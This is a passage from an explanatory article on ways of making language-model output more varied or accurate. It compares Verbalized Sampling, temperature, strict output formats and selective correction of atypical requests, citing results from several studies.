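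In one experiment, the team asked for US states and compared the answers with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of web text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.13 for GPT-4.1's stated probabilities. It was 0.44 for a plain list, which treats all states as equally likely, and 14.9 for repeated single answers.

This result also shows a limit of the method. Output that closely matches the training text keeps that text's imbalance, so states that writers mention often still appear more often than the rest. Verbalized Sampling may undo the sharpening that happened after pretraining, but it leaves the pretrained model's prior in place.

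Stated probabilities are not always so accurate. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models' stated confidence was mostly between 80 and 100 per cent. In one of the studies it cites, asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers with probabilities made its confidence more accurate on two sets of questions and less accurate on a third.

### Effects on variety, quality and accuracy

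For creative writing, the team collected 30 responses to each of 100 prompts per task and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score their quality. The table gives the results for stories, where "list" means asking for five stories but not their probabilities.

| Model | Diversity: single, list, Verbalized Sampling | Quality: single, list, Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17.2, 24.6, 27.6 | 50.1, 44.8, 43.4 |
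| GPT-4.1 | 19.0, 27.8, 29.2 | 59.7, 54.9, 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4, 29.6, 34.6 | 65.8, 66.2, 65.9 |
| o3 | 25.6, 30.4, 36.2 | 70.7, 71.8, 71.5 |

Verbalized Sampling increased variety in every model, but only the stronger models maintained the quality of their output. For GPT-4.1, asking for a plain list of outputs gave most of the gain. Human ratings of another model's jokes followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes scored 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling.

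In the dialogue test, models played people whom someone was trying to persuade to donate to charity. The team compared the simulated donations with real ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It averaged 0.39 with ordinary prompting and 0.20 with Verbalized Sampling, so the overall distribution of donations became more realistic. However, the models were only slightly better at predicting what a particular person would give, with the average error falling from 0.649 to 0.625.

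In the next table, the first two columns of results come from 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as naming a US state. The last two come from 300 factual questions with one right answer each, from a test called SimpleQA.

| Prompt | Share of right answers produced | Responses that were right | One right answer: main response right | One right answer: any of five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
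| Single request | 10% | 100% | 31.0% | 43.0% |
| List | 64% | 96% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 67% | 96% | 32.9% | 44.8% |

Average accuracy on the factual questions did not fall, though Qwen3-235B's dropped from 41.6 to 38.1 per cent. The extra variety added few correct answers that the model would otherwise have missed. SimpleQA tests memory, so these figures do not show what would happen on a reasoning problem whose prompt contains the deciding fact.

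Tests from 2026 confirm the gain in variety but show a larger loss of quality. In *Creative Priming* (2026), Verbalized Sampling lowered the judged quality of GPT-5.4's responses from 89.7 to 85.2 and GPT-5-nano's from 90.6 to 83.2. The models in that test were instructed to choose unlikely responses, which may explain part of the drop. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports that the method produced the most novel output in every comparison, usually with the lowest quality.

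Much of the gain may come from asking for many answers at once. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that did not ask for probabilities. Asking for every answer in a single response produced a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. For a user who only wants more options, asking for a plain list may be enough.

### Raising the temperature

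Temperature is a setting in the software that chooses each token. At temperature T, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, so a temperature of 3 applied to whole jokes would exactly reverse the sharpening in the γ = 3 example. But the software applies temperature to one token at a time, even where only one token makes sense. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) notes that errors and nonsense become more likely as the temperature rises.

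The main problem with using temperature to correct reasoning errors is that it adds no evidence about which answer is right. If a model favours a common answer over a rare one by 99 to 1, a temperature of 2 reduces the odds to about 10 to 1. The rare answer's probability rises from 1 to 9 per cent whether or not it is right, and the common answer is still more likely, so a vote over many samples would usually return it. A clue in the prompt, by contrast, raises the rare answer's probability only in the cases where the clue appears.

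Raising the temperature can also fail to make output more varied. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 for versions of one model saved at different stages of training. The similarity among stories changed appreciably only for the instruction-tuned version, where it fell from 99.2 to 76.9. In the poem tests by Zhang and colleagues, combining a higher temperature with Verbalized Sampling balanced variety and quality better than a higher temperature alone.

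### Strict output formats

Many corrections require a model to fill in a fixed structure, and Verbalized Sampling also requires tagged responses with numbers. In the 2024 study that Jo cites, *Let Me Speak Freely?* by Tam, Wu and colleagues, stricter formats generally reduced reasoning performance more. Formats may also make open-ended output less varied. Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* that the role markers in chat templates make responses more alike, even at high temperatures.

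Later tests of how formats affect reasoning gave more mixed results. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models with four formats. All six models with downloadable weights lost accuracy on average. Requesting a format caused most of the loss (3.9 points), and software that blocks format-breaking tokens caused less (1.6 points). Three recent closed models lost almost nothing when the prompt alone asked for the format, and often improved.

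Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much a structured format reduces accuracy depends on how close a task is to a model's limits. The table shows accuracy on hard competition mathematics when models reasoned freely, reasoned inside JSON (a format of labelled fields that programs can read), or reasoned first and then converted the result to JSON.

| Model | Free reasoning | Reasoning inside JSON | Reasoning first, JSON afterwards |
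|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

The two 2026 papers disagree about Claude Haiku 4.5. Answering in JSON did not hurt its performance in Lee and colleagues' tests, but it did in Fan's. A likely reason is that Fan used harder problems and required many fields, and the token limit cut off many of Haiku's answers. The limit does not explain every loss, since GPT-4o mini still did worse with JSON when the limit was four times as high. Both papers recommend letting the model reason before it formats its answer.

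### Correcting every request or only suspected cases

Whether to use a correction on every request depends on how common atypical cases are. Suppose 5 per cent of requests are atypical, and a correction adds 500 tokens, raises accuracy on atypical requests from 20 to 70 per cent, and lowers accuracy on ordinary requests from 98 to 94 per cent. The last row is based on a hypothetical detector that flags 80 per cent of atypical requests and 10 per cent of ordinary ones.

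| Correction applied | Atypical requests | Ordinary requests | All requests | Extra tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 98% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Always | 70% | 94% | 92.8% | 500 |
| Only to flagged requests | 60% | 97.6% | 95.7% | 68, plus the detector |

With these figures, applying the correction to every request makes the model worse overall unless more than 7.4 per cent of requests are atypical. Even a rough detector of atypical requests does better, because it leaves most ordinary requests uncorrected.

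Token use varies widely. Verbalized Sampling with five candidates produces about five times as much output as a single response, which is wasteful if the user wants only one. When Fan had GPT-4o mini reason inside a detailed JSON structure, the model used 852 tokens instead of 752 and got fewer answers right.

Atypical cases are difficult to detect because a strong prior can make a model repeat the same wrong answer across samples. One approach is to ask the question again without a detail that should matter, such as the purpose of a trip. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored that detail. But an unchanged answer is also expected when the detail is irrelevant, so this check can only flag requests for closer review, and it requires a second model call.

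*Control the Temperature* (2025) uses a trained classifier to predict, at each token, whether random sampling is likely to spoil the answer, and switches to the most probable token when the risk is high. This improved the balance between quality and variety in reasoning tasks, but each model needs its own classifier.

Liu and colleagues made the decision once per request, using a program trained to predict which of 18 models would give the best set of varied answers. They scored each set by adding up the quality of its distinct answers, as a share of the maximum possible. The best single model scored 23.8 per cent, the program's choices scored 26.3 per cent, and a perfect choice for every request would have scored 33.0 per cent. The program therefore achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over the best single model. Neither study tested a detector for cases where a model's usual answer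 is wrong. Training one would require examples of both atypical and ordinary requests.
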